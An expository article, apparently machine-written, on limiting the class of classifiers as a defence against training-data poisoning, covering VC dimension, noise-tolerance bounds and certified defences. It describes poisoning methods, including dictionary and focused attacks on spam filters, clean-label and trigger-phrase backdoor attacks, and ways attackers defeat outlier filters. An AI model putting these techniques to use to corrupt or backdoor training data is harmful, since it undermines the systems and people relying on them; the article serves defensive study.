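# Restricting the class of feasible classifiers as a defence against data poisoning

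## Hypothesis classes and poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds misleading examples to a machine-learning system's training data so that the resulting model makes errors that suit the attacker. One defence is to limit in advance which models the system can select. Poisoned examples can then only change which permitted model the system selects, and it takes many of them to make it select one that fits the clean data badly. However, the permitted set may exclude the model that would have worked best without an attack.

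### Choosing a classifier from a class

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns "spam" or "legitimate". The training procedure, called the learner, receives a training set of n labelled emails and outputs a classifier h. The training error of h is the share of those n emails that it mislabels, and its test error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh email from the same source. The learner can compute the training error exactly but can only estimate the test error.

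The hypothesis class, written H, is the set of classifiers from which the learner may choose; "class of feasible classifiers" means the same thing. The simplest way to choose is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the member of H with the lowest training error:

h_S = the h in H that minimises (1/n) × (number of training examples with h(x) ≠ y)

In practice, programs usually minimise a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets an example more badly wrong. They use a loss instead of a count of errors because the count is hard to optimise. Counting errors is enough for the explanation here.

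A learner that can pick any rule may overfit. For example, a filter that stores every training email with its label and calls everything else legitimate has zero training error, but it will never stop a new piece of spam. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner that sees fewer than half of the possible inputs can fail in a similar way. For any such learner, there is a task that some classifier solves perfectly, but on which the learner has a test error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Learning therefore requires an assumption about the task before seeing the data, and this assumption is usually made by choosing H.

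The usual measure of a class's size is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Counting members doesn't work for comparing classes, since even very simple classes can be infinite.

A simple spam filter counts the suspicious words in an email and marks it as spam if there are at least a of them. The class contains one such filter for each threshold a. A single email can get either label, depending on a. But if one email has three suspicious words and another has eight, any threshold that marks the first as spam also marks the second. The class can produce every possible labelling of one email but never of two, so its VC dimension is 1.

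If the filter also counts links, each email becomes a point in the plane, and a straight line separates spam from the rest. When three emails lie at the corners of a triangle, a line can cut off any one corner or leave all three on the same side, which gives all eight labellings. No set of four points allows all sixteen labellings. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Straight lines in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3. Sutherland (2025) proves more generally, in the lecture notes *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, that linear classifiers with an offset have VC dimension k + 1 on k features, where a feature is any measured property of the input, such as the count of one word. A linear filter that uses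 10,000 word counts therefore has VC dimension 10,001.

The VC dimension often matches the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. A class built from sine waves with frequency as its only parameter has infinite VC dimension.

A low VC dimension limits the number of labellings that any training set, poisoned or not, can produce. Twenty emails have 1,048,576 possible labellings, but thresholds can produce at most 21 of them, and a class of VC dimension 3 can produce at most 1,351, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

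The test error of an ERM learner is the sum of its approximation error and its estimation error. The approximation error is the test error of the best classifier in H, which more data cannot reduce. The estimation error is the additional test error from choosing a different classifier in H based on a finite sample. In the realizable setting, some classifier in H makes no errors, so the approximation error is zero. The agnostic setting does not assume that such a classifier exists. Halving the estimation error takes roughly twice as much data in the realizable setting and about four times as much in the agnostic setting.

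Enlarging H can only lower the approximation error, but it gives the estimation error more room. Sutherland derives a bound that shows how much. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error of ERM is at most

√( (2d/n) × (log n + 1 − log d) ) + √( (2/n) × log(2/δ) )

where d is the VC dimension and n is at least d. Put in 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence. For straight lines in the plane the bound comes to about 0.10. For linear classifiers on 1,000 features it comes to about 0.84, which is no guarantee at all, given that a coin toss has an error of 0.5. These are worst-case figures that hold for every possible source of data, and real filters with thousands of features often do far better. Still, they explain why people restrict their classes when nobody is attacking: a smaller class costs some approximation error and buys a more reliable choice. The cost of a restriction,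 in what follows, is the rise in approximation error when the learner moves from the full class to the smaller one.

### What the attacker can do

The bound above assumes that every training example comes independently from the same source as the test data. Poisoning violates this assumption. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) models poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker sees n clean examples and adds εn of its own, where ε is the attacker's budget. The defender trains on all of them without knowing which are which, and incurs the test loss of the resulting model. The attacker can add examples but not alter existing ones, on the grounds that systems constantly take in new reviews, feedback and claims, whereas changing stored data would require breaking into the system.

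*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker more power by letting it replace a fraction η of the training set, rather than only add to it. The two budgets are close when small. Adding 3% to a clean set makes 2.9% of the final set poisoned, but adding 30% makes only 23% of it poisoned. Replacement also removes clean examples. If only a few clean emails determine how the filter classifies a certain kind of email, an attacker who can delete them may need very little poison to change that classification.

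Theorists mostly assume that the attacker knows everything, including the clean data and the learning algorithm, and hence the class H. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this with the security principle that a system's safety should not depend on secrecy, and add that determined attackers can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, distinguishes perfect, limited and zero knowledge. An attacker with limited knowledge can collect similar data, train a stand-in model, and design the poison against that. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, notes that knowledge of the test inputs is a separate matter, since poison made for one particular input should not be expected to work on another. A defence that survives the all-knowing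 attacker also survives weaker ones. A defence that fails against the all-knowing attacker may still work against weaker ones, because an attack that works only with perfect knowledge may be rare in practice.

Attacks differ in what they are for, and the size of the class matters differently for each.

An *indiscriminate* attack tries to raise the error on all test data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes one against SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how strongly it suggests spam. This "dictionary attack" sends emails full of common words. The filter files them as spam, learns that common words suggest spam, and starts to block legitimate mail. Relatively few such emails in a training set of 10,000 did serious harm. Even the weakest version, which used a standard English dictionary, made the filter block about 10% of legitimate messages,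 enough, in the researchers' judgment, to make it unusable.

A *targeted* attack aims at one test point, or a small group of them, that the attacker knows in advance. In the same experiments, a "focused attack" tried to block one message, as a business might try to block orders sent to a rival. The attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word of the message correctly and put the correct guesses into spam. Across 200 target messages, the attack did about as much damage to its target as a dictionary attack with 90,000 words. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who wants only their own application approved and has no interest in the bank's other decisions.

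In a *clean-label* attack, every poisoned example carries its correct label. This limits the attacker's methods but not their goals, so a targeted attack can also be clean-label. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) considers this restriction realistic wherever someone other than the attacker labels the data. For instance, people can submit files to a malware database, but antivirus tools label them. For spam, Barreno and colleagues imagine a seller who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The first message sent is harmless, and the filter correctly labels it legitimate. But the two messages contain the same words, so a filter that only counts words will let the advertisement through as well.

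A *backdoor* attack makes the model err only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might add emails with an odd phrase in the footer to a spam filter's training set, labelled as legitimate, and later put the same phrase in spam to get it past the filter. NIST notes that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in routine measures of accuracy. A backdoor can leave those measures unchanged, provided the hypothesis class has enough excess capacity, called memorization capacity, to learn the trigger along with the real task.

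Data poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users and picked up offensive statements from them.

### Restricting classifiers and removing outliers

Readers who go from here to the research papers will meet the phrase "feasible set" with another meaning. In Steinhardt and colleagues, and in later work by the same three researchers, it is a set of data points. Their defender throws out suspicious examples and then trains on what remains:

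θ̂ = the θ in Θ that minimises L(θ; (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F)

Here D_c is the clean data, D_p the poison, and L the total loss of the model with parameters θ. F is the feasible set, the region of examples that the defender keeps, and Θ is the hypothesis class, the set of allowed models. A defender can shrink F and Θ at the same time. Outlier removal shrinks F, which limits the examples an attacker can get into the training data, while restricting the hypothesis class shrinks Θ, which limits the models the learner can choose in response.

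A common form of outlier removal computes the average example of each class and discards points too far from it, but poisoned data can shift those averages. Steinhardt and colleagues tested this defence on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, with 30% poison added. They could certify that no attack would push the error above about 7% if the defender knew the true averages. A real defender has to compute the averages from the poisoned data, and in that case the researchers' attack shifted them enough to raise the error to 40%.

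Other detectors do no better against an attacker who plans for them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked five kinds. They beat one that discards points far from their neighbours by placing the poisoned points in tight clusters, so each had close neighbours. For detectors based on averages, they searched for the most harmful positions inside F. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a linear spam filter on the Enron email collection from 3% to 24%.

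Poisoned training data cannot change a hypothesis class that was fixed before any data arrived. A defender loses this advantage by using possibly poisoned data to choose the restriction, for example when deciding which features to keep, because the attacker can then influence the class as well.

### Forms of restriction

The most direct restriction is to use fewer features. Cutting a linear filter's vocabulary from 10,000 words to 1,000 lowers its VC dimension from 10,001 to 1,001, and any word outside the vocabulary is useless to the attacker.

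Bounding the weights of a linear classifier changes the loss without restricting the available decision rules. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and classifies by the sign of the total. Halving every weight and the offset doesn't change the sign, so a cap on their overall size leaves every decision rule available and the VC dimension unchanged. But with small weights the classifier cannot be very confident about any example, and this alters which rule has the lowest total loss when some examples are poisoned.

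Regularisation is a soft way to restrict the class of classifiers. The learner minimises the training loss plus a penalty, which is λ times some measure of complexity, often the sum of the squared weights. Large weights remain available, but the learner chooses them only if they reduce the training loss by more than they increase the penalty. Koh and colleagues warn that more regularisation can make a learner easier to attack.

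Developers usually restrict large neural networks by limiting the number or arrangement of parameters. They can train a smaller network, or prune a large one by deleting some of its weights or neurons. Pruning is a restriction in a looser sense, because it generally happens after the network has learned from the poisoned data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how fine-tuning can change a large existing model. It forces the change in each weight matrix to be the product of two thin matrices, whose shorter dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an unrestricted change has about 16.8 million free parameters, and a rank-8 change has 65,536.

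Learning theorists began studying maliciously corrupted examples in the 1980s. In the security literature, an early proposal to restrict the class came from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They proposed using regularisation to constrain the functions a learner considers, and listed this as a defence against both targeted and indiscriminate poisoning. They reasoned that a penalty smooths away complexity an attacker might exploit, and that a learner with more prior information depends less on fitting the data exactly. They also recognised that this reduces the influence of legitimate data as well as poisoned data, and they described their proposed defences as speculative.

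## What an attacker can do to average error

When the learner chooses a classifier by counting mistakes, simple arithmetic gives a limit on how much an indiscriminate attack can raise average error. The limit is the same whether the class contains ten classifiers or infinitely many. Restricting the class can still help, but only if it removes the classifiers that the attacker could otherwise make the learner choose.

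### A limit from counting mistakes

Suppose the learner applies ERM, counting mistakes, to n clean examples and εn poisoned ones. Write h* for the classifier in H with the fewest mistakes on the clean examples, and ĥ for the one the learner picks. At worst, h* gets every poisoned example wrong, so its total is at most its clean mistakes plus εn. The learner preferred ĥ, so the total for ĥ is no higher, and its clean mistakes alone can't be higher either. Dividing by n gives

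clean training error of ĥ ≤ clean training error of h* + ε

An attacker who adds 3% poisoned data can therefore lower this learner's accuracy on the clean training data by at most 3 percentage points, however the poisoned points are chosen.

A classifier is reachable if some choice of poison makes the learner pick it. Every reachable classifier has an error on clean data within ε of the best one's. If the attacker adds 3% poison (ε = 0.03) and the best classifier gets 2% of the clean data wrong, removing classifiers that get 40% wrong doesn't help, because the attacker could never have made the learner pick them. A restriction helps by removing classifiers that are nearly as good as the best, so that the next best is more than ε worse.

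A classifier must lie within ε of the best to be reachable, but that isn't always enough. The attacker also needs inputs on which the target classifier disagrees with its better rivals. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) give a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed to produce a chosen target. For any rival, the number is at least the amount by which the target's loss on the clean data exceeds the rival's, divided by the most that one poisoned example can favour the target over that rival. If the loss is a count of mistakes, one example can favour the target by at most one mistake, and the bound reduces to the inequality above.

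Suya and colleagues use convex losses, under which one example can count for much more than one mistake. They attacked a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Their attack had to add 1,737 images to the 13,007 clean ones to lower test accuracy from 98.9% to 94.6%, and they calculated that no attack could produce the same classifier with fewer than 874. A classifier that distinguished photographs of dogs from photographs of fish was much easier to poison. Adding 32 images to its 1,800, or 1.8%, lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, from 98.5% to 89.8%. The convex loss may partly explain why accuracy fell by so much more than the percentage of poison added. This classifier also had more features (2,048) than training examples, so its training error was a poor guide to its test error.

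### Five thresholds against all of them

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a classifier with threshold a labels every input at or above a as positive. The learner has 1,000 evenly spaced clean examples, and the attacker adds 50, so ε is 0.05. The full class contains every threshold, and a restricted class contains only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Suppose the true threshold is 0.5. Against the full class, the attacker puts all 50 examples just below 0.55 and labels them negative. The true threshold gets these 50 wrong. A threshold of 0.55 gets them right, but mislabels the 50 clean examples between 0.5 and 0.55, so the two thresholds tie. If the attacker moves the poisoned examples very slightly lower, a threshold just above them makes fewer mistakes than the true one, so the attacker can push the error to almost 5%. In the restricted class, the nearest alternatives are 0.25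 and 0.75, which each mislabel 250 clean examples, so 50 poisoned examples are too few to change which threshold the learner picks.

If the true threshold is 0.4 instead, the full class behaves as before, but the best threshold in the restricted class is 0.5, which mislabels the 100 clean examples between 0.4 and 0.5. The next best, 0.25, mislabels 150. If the attacker adds 50 examples at 0.45 and labels them positive, both thresholds make 150 errors on the training data, and the error on clean data rises from 10% to 15% if the learner breaks the tie in favour of 0.25. The added examples are correctly labelled, since 0.45 lies above the true threshold. In the full class, correctly labelled examples could never make another threshold fit better than the true one, which classifies them all correctly.

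| True threshold | Class | Error without attack | Damage | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all thresholds | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | five thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | all thresholds | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | five thresholds | 10% | 5% | 15% |

In general, the error under attack is the best error in the full class, plus the increase in best error caused by the restriction, plus the damage the attack does within the restricted class. With the full class, the increase is zero and the damage is at most ε. So a restriction that raises the best error by more than ε is worse than no restriction, even if it blocks the attack completely. A restriction that raises it by less may reduce the error under attack, depending on how many classifiers it leaves close to the best.

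The defender usually doesn't know the true threshold. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the five-threshold class has an average error under attack of 0.0625 + 2ε², for ε up to 0.25, while the full class has an error of ε. With 50 poisoned examples, the average error is 6.75% for the five-threshold class and 5% for the full class. With 200, it is 14.25% and 20%. The two classes have equal error at about 73 poisoned examples. A crude restriction chosen without knowledge of the task is therefore a poor defence against small attacks. To do better, the defender needs to know roughly where the true threshold lies. With 50 poisoned examples, the five-threshold class has the lower error whenever the true threshold is within 0.05 of one of the five.

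### From training error to test error

The inequality concerns error on the clean training examples, but users care about new inputs. The difference between the two adds the estimation error that a learner faces without any attacker:

test error of ĥ ≤ best test error in H + ε + estimation error

With 10,000 clean examples, an attacker who adds 3% poisoned examples raises Sutherland's bound for linear classifiers by about 0.03, whether they use two features (from about 0.10 to 0.13) or 1,000 (from 0.84 to 0.87).

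The VC dimension d matters only through the estimation error, which shrinks with more data. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best achievable estimation error without poison is proportional to √(d/n) in the agnostic setting. But if the attacker keeps contributing the same fraction of the data, more data does not reduce the ε term. A smaller class therefore helps most when clean data is scarce, and it helps for the same reason it would without an attacker.

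### Malicious noise

ERM can lose up to ε, but another learning algorithm might lose less. Learning theorists had mostly settled whether one can before anyone spoke of data poisoning. In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, each training example has a probability η of coming from an attacker, who may choose both the input and the label. Otherwise it comes from the clean source, whose examples some classifier in H labels perfectly. The attacker can't remove clean examples. On average there are η/(1−η) poisoned examples for each clean one, so this ratio corresponds to ε in the inequality above.

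Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee a test error of α only if the noise rate η is less than α/(1+α). (They write ε for the target error, but here ε already stands for the poisoned fraction.) To guarantee 10% error, for example, the noise rate must be below about 9.1%, or one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. Equivalently, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1−η). The counting argument allows the same amount of damage, so with enough data ERM does as well as any learner that must give each input a definite label.

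To prove this, Kearns and Li construct two situations that look identical to the learner but require different answers. Their version uses separate sources of positive and negative examples, but a single source of email shows the idea. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clean emails are copies of one newsletter. The attacker adds 100 more copies with the wrong label, which is "spam" if the newsletter is legitimate and "legitimate" if it is spam. Either way, the training data contains 200 copies, half with each label, and nothing in it shows which half is genuine. Whichever label the filter gives the newsletter, it mislabels 10% of clean mail in one of the two situations.

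The argument requires only two classifiers in H that agree on one input and disagree on another. Hanneke and colleagues point out that any class with at least three members contains such a pair. Cutting a filter's vocabulary from 10,000 words to ten therefore doesn't improve the guarantee.

The impossibility result concerns the worst possible source of data, so it is consistent with the threshold example, where a restriction blocked the attack completely. Restricting the class to five thresholds kept the learner at 0.5 because a quarter of all inputs lay between each threshold and the next. If only 5% of inputs had lain between 0.5 and 0.75, the same 50 poisoned examples could have moved the learner to 0.75. A restriction can do better than the general limit only if the data happen to separate the remaining classifiers.

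The size of the class does affect how much data the learner needs. Kearns and Li showed that if η is below α/4, the learner can keep its true error to at most α by finding a classifier that disagrees with at most a fraction α/2 of the training data. The correct classifier disagrees with only about α/4 of the examples, while a classifier with a true error above α disagrees with about 3α/4 or more, even if every poisoned example agrees with it. For a finite class, the learner can tell them apart with (24/α) × (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples of each label, where |H| is the number of classifiers and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For 10% error and 95% confidence, that is about 2,500 examples of each label for a class of a thousand classifiers and 4,200 for a class of a million.

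The number of examples a learner needs grows faster as the noise rate approaches the highest tolerable rate. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs on the order of α/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where α is the target error, d is the VC dimension, and Δ is the gap between the noise rate and that limit. If the target error is 10% and the noise rate is one percentage point below the limit, each additional unit of VC dimension requires about 100 more examples, up to a constant factor.

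A larger class does lower the tolerable noise rate when the learner sees only positive examples, a setting Kearns and Li also studied. One example is a spam filter trained only on legitimate mail. Suppose there are 101 rare kinds of message, of which one is spam and the other 100 together make up 10% of legitimate mail, or 0.1% each. An attacker can make the spam look like the rest by inserting it at a rate of about 0.1%. For a class of VC dimension d, the tolerable rate is below α/(d−1) if the learner must succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/d. Halving d therefore roughly doubles this ceiling. The limit does not apply when the learner sees both positive and negative examples.

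### Nasty noise

An attacker who can replace examples does more harm than one who only adds them. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) lets the attacker see the whole clean training set, choose which examples to remove, and put others in their place. The number of replacements is random but averages a fraction η of the set.

By replacing ηn training examples, an attacker can remove ηn of a bad classifier's mistakes from the training set and add ηn mistakes for the best classifier. ERM can therefore pick a classifier that makes up to 2ηn more mistakes on the clean data than the best one. Bshouty and colleagues proved that, for any non-trivial class, no learner can guarantee an error below 2η, and that for any class of finite VC dimension, a learner can get arbitrarily close to 2η given enough examples.

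The newsletter example shows why the factor is two. If 100 of 1,000 emails are copies of the newsletter, the attacker can relabel 50 of them to leave half with each label. Changing 5% of the data therefore puts 10% of clean mail at risk, whereas an attacker who could only add emails had to add 100 for the same effect. In the threshold example, replacing 50 examples pushes the full class to 10% error. The five-threshold class does no worse than before, with no error when the true threshold is 0.5 and 15% error when it is 0.4, because the next closest thresholds are too far away for the attacker's extra power to matter.

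Until recently, it was unclear whether nasty noise is fundamentally harder than malicious noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, considered learners whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If such a learner works for every source of inputs and reaches error e under malicious noise at rate η, they can convert it into one that reaches error 1.01 × (e(1−η) + η) under nasty noise at the same rate. Putting in the best malicious-noise error, η/(1−η), gives 1.01 × 2η. The conversion works because deleting clean examples amounts to changing the source of inputs, and the learner already works for every source.

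The equivalence does not hold for learners designed for one known source. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues constructed classes for which the malicious noise rate that efficient learners can tolerate exceeds the nasty rate by an arbitrarily large factor. The labels of some inputs in these classes encode a secret key. An attacker who can only add examples has to place a false label next to a true one, so the learner can detect the contradiction and identify which part of the key is unreliable, whereas an attacker who replaces examples can alter the key without leaving a contradiction. The classes are artificial, and the gap comes entirely from limits on computation. With unlimited time, searching H for the classifier with the fewest mistakes keeps the error proportional to η under both kinds of noise.

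### Learners that answer with probabilities

The newsletter argument assumes that the filter gives every email a definite label. A filter that tosses a coin for each copy of the newsletter mislabels half of them in either situation, so its expected error is 5% instead of a possible 10%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out how much randomness can help in general:

| Attacker | Lowest guaranteed error, definite labels | Lowest guaranteed error, random labels | Both at η = 5% |
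|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1−η) | half of η/(1−η) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Nasty, unknown source of inputs | 2η | 1.5η | 10% and 7.5% |
| Nasty, known source of inputs | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |

The VC dimension again does not appear in the limits, only in the number of examples needed to approach them. The learner in the last row can use a large enough set of unlabelled inputs that the attacker hasn't touched instead of a full description of the source.

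These learners have to use classifiers outside the restricted class H. The one for malicious noise chooses randomly among majority votes of seven classifiers from H. Blanc proved that choosing randomly among members of H can't reach the same guarantees, even when the VC dimension is 1. A defender who will deploy only a member of H, perhaps because it is easy to inspect, therefore gives up some protection. Allowing votes among seven members raises the VC dimension by at most a constant factor.

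Randomness also matters less in practice than the table suggests. The worst case requires one input, like the newsletter, to make up a sizeable share of the data. When no input is that common, Blanc shows how to turn the random predictions into definite ones with nearly the same error.

### Where the size of the class comes back

Against an indiscriminate attack, a smaller class reduces the amount of data needed but leaves the guaranteed limit on damage unchanged. In targeted attacks, however, the achievable error grows with the VC dimension. The conclusion about indiscriminate attacks assumes unlimited computation. Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes can take impossibly long, and the methods used in practice are more sensitive to the size of the class.

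Kearns and Li give a general method for making any efficient learner tolerate some noise. They run the learner many times on fresh batches of s examples, in the hope that at least one batch is free of poison, and keep the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on further data. This works for noise rates up to roughly (ln s)/s. For batches of 1,000, that is about 0.7%, and about one batch in a thousand is then clean. A class with a larger d needs larger batches, so the tolerable rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/d. For some classes, other efficient learners tolerate far more noise than this general method does.

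Requiring a margin is another restriction that helps efficient learners. A linear classifier has margin γ if no input lies closer than γ to its boundary. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* describes an efficient algorithm that tolerates a noise rate proportional to αγ√(log(1/γ)), compared with αγ for earlier efficient algorithms. When γ is small, both rates increase with γ, so a defender who can arrange the features to widen the margin can tolerate more poisoned data.

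The number of parameters can matter even when the learner uses a robust training method. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies linear models trained by gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps, with a defence that limits how far any one example can pull each step. With H honest examples and P poisoned ones, once the model has at least 169 × H²/P² parameters, an attacker can almost always choose poison that makes training settle on any model they like. With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, this happens at about 1.7 million parameters. In high dimensions, honest examples pull in nearly unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while the attacker can make every poisoned example pull the same way. The theorem assumes that honest inputs have no preferred direction, which is rarely true of real data. But in Hoang's experiments on images of digits and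 clothing, reducing the number of features still made the model less vulnerable to poisoning, though also less expressive.

Published attacks on neural networks have often done only modest damage. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports that an earlier attack, which added 3% poison to a collection of handwritten digits, lowered accuracy by 2.8 points for logistic regression, a simple linear model, by 1.5 for a basic neural network and by 1.1 for a convolutional network, a type designed for images. The larger models lost less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of colour photographs, a much deeper network lost 5.5 points.

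A weak attack may just be badly optimised, since the attacker has to predict how the poison will affect a whole training run. To distinguish this from a target that can't be reached, Lu and colleagues calculated the minimum amount of poison needed to produce a given target model. For common classifiers such as logistic regression, no choice of poison can produce many harmful targets until the poisoned fraction passes a threshold. Linear regression with a squared loss has no such threshold if the attacker can choose inputs and labels of any size, so even a tiny fraction of poison can produce any model.

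## Linear classifiers with bounded weights

When a learner minimises the number of training mistakes, each poisoned example adds at most one to the total. Most linear classifiers instead minimise a convex loss, to which a single example can add thousands. Bounding both the classifier's weights and the size of the inputs limits how much each example can add to the loss.

### How much one example can count

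Write ⟨θ, x⟩ for the weighted sum of features, or score, whose sign decides how a linear classifier with weights θ labels the input x. (A feature that always equals 1 supplies the offset.) If the label y is +1 or −1, the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)

The loss is zero if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. If the score has the wrong sign, the loss grows with its size and has no maximum. An email that a filter misclassifies with a score of 1,000 has a loss of 1,001, the same as the combined loss of 1,001 emails exactly on the boundary. An attacker who can place an example anywhere can keep moving it outwards until the learner changes the model to accommodate it. Steinhardt and colleagues note that a single poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily.

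Now suppose that the weight vector has length at most ρ and every input has length at most R, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. Every score then lies between −ρR and ρR, so no example can have a loss above 1 + ρR. Let θ* be the model in the class with the lowest loss on the clean data, and θ̂ the one the learner picks. With all losses divided by n,

clean loss of θ̂ ≤ clean loss of θ* + ε(1 + ρR)

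The reasoning is the same as for counted mistakes, except that θ* can now have a loss of up to 1 + ρR on each poisoned example, instead of one mistake. With 3% poison and R = 1, the attack can raise the clean loss by at most 0.06 if ρ = 1, and by at most 0.33 if ρ = 10. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so a limit on the average loss is also a limit on the error rate.

### Choosing how tight to make the bound

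A small ρ reduces the possible damage but raises the loss when there is no attack, because a classifier with small weights can't give any example a high score. Suppose R = 1, every clean example lies on the correct side of the best boundary at a distance of exactly 0.2, and the two classes have the same average in every direction parallel to the boundary. The lowest possible clean loss is then 1 − 0.2ρ for ρ up to 5, where it reaches zero.

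| Weight bound ρ | Lowest clean loss | Damage at most | Sum of the two | Best guarantee on clean training loss | Gap between training and test loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Tightening ρ from 10 to 5 appears to improve the guarantee from 0.33 to 0.18. But the learner's total loss is no higher than that of any model in the class, so the comparison doesn't have to be with θ*. For any model θ, define

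U(θ) = clean loss of θ + ε × (highest loss that any permitted poisoned example has under θ)

The clean loss after an attack is at most U(θ) for every θ in the class, so it is at most the smallest of these values. The class with ρ = 10 contains the model of length 5, for which U is 0.18, so the guarantee for this class is also 0.18. Tightening ρ removes models from the class and leaves U unchanged for the rest, so it can lower the limit on damage but not the limit on total training loss.

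The advantage of a smaller ρ lies in the step from training loss to test loss. Steinhardt and colleagues use a standard result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ for every model in the class by at most

ρR × ( √(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) )

The last column of the table gives this figure for 10,000 clean examples and 95% confidence. Unlike the VC bound, it doesn't depend on the number of features. Adding it to the guarantee on training loss gives 0.89, 0.34 and 0.50, so ρ = 5 is the best of the three values.

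If the attacker adds more than 20% poison in this example, the model with all weights at zero has the lowest U. That U is above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

A learner with a poor guarantee on its loss can still have a low error rate. When ρR is at most 1, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩ is never negative, so the "max" in the hinge loss has no effect. The learner then maximises the average of y⟨θ, x⟩, and its weights point in the direction of the average of y·x over the training set. In the example, the clean data contribute a vector of length 0.2 to this average, and 3% poison contributes one of length at most 0.03. Every clean example stays on the correct side, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 is more than 0.03. The learner with ρ = 1 therefore makes no errors on the clean training data, although the upper bound on its loss is 0.86. On other data, this learner may misclassify clean examples that a linear classifier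 could separate, because it uses only averages.

### A certificate and an attack from one calculation

Steinhardt and colleagues used U to calculate how much damage any attack could do to a given data set. For a defender who keeps only the examples in a region F, they approximate the worst test loss by the minimax loss

M = max over poison D_p in F of [ min over θ in Θ of (1/n) × L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) ]

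The attacker chooses poison to make the lowest achievable total loss as high as possible. Using M as a limit on test loss assumes that training and test loss are close and that the filter doesn't discard clean examples that matter.

M is hard to compute directly because the attacker must choose all εn examples together. If the defender has to commit to a model first, the attacker's best response is easy to find: repeat the single most harmful example εn times. This order of play favours the attacker, so the lowest value of U is at least M. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and repeats three steps εn times:

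1. Find the example in F with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to the attack.
2. Calculate U for the current model, and keep the lowest value so far.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its clean loss plus ε times its loss on the new example, keeping the weights within ρ.

The lowest U is the certificate, an upper limit on M. The collected examples are a real attack, and training on them together with the clean data gives a lower limit on M. The difference between the two limits is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its successive models did, on average, than the best single model in hindsight. For a convex loss, this regret shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. A small difference means the attack is close to the best possible by this measure.

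The researchers applied this to support vector machines, with a filter based on the true class averages. The filter measured each example's distance from its class average, both in total and along the line between the two averages. With 30% poison, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on handwritten 1s and 7s (MNIST-1-7) or on photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish). The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

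These limits are well below the poisoned fraction only because the filter restricts the poison. Bounded weights alone could not produce limits this low, since ε(1 + ρR) is never less than ε. For U to be 0.07 when ε is 0.3, no permitted example can have a loss above about 0.23. A misclassified example would have a loss of at least 1, so the model behind the certificate must classify every permitted poisoned example correctly.

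The same filter gave little protection on IMDB film reviews, where 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that an attacker can use the irrelevant words to build harmful examples that still pass the filter.

When the filter had to compute the averages from data with 30% poison, it no longer protected Dogfish or the digits. The error rose to 22% on Dogfish and 40% on the digits. With up to 5% poison, the researchers could still certify both data sets.

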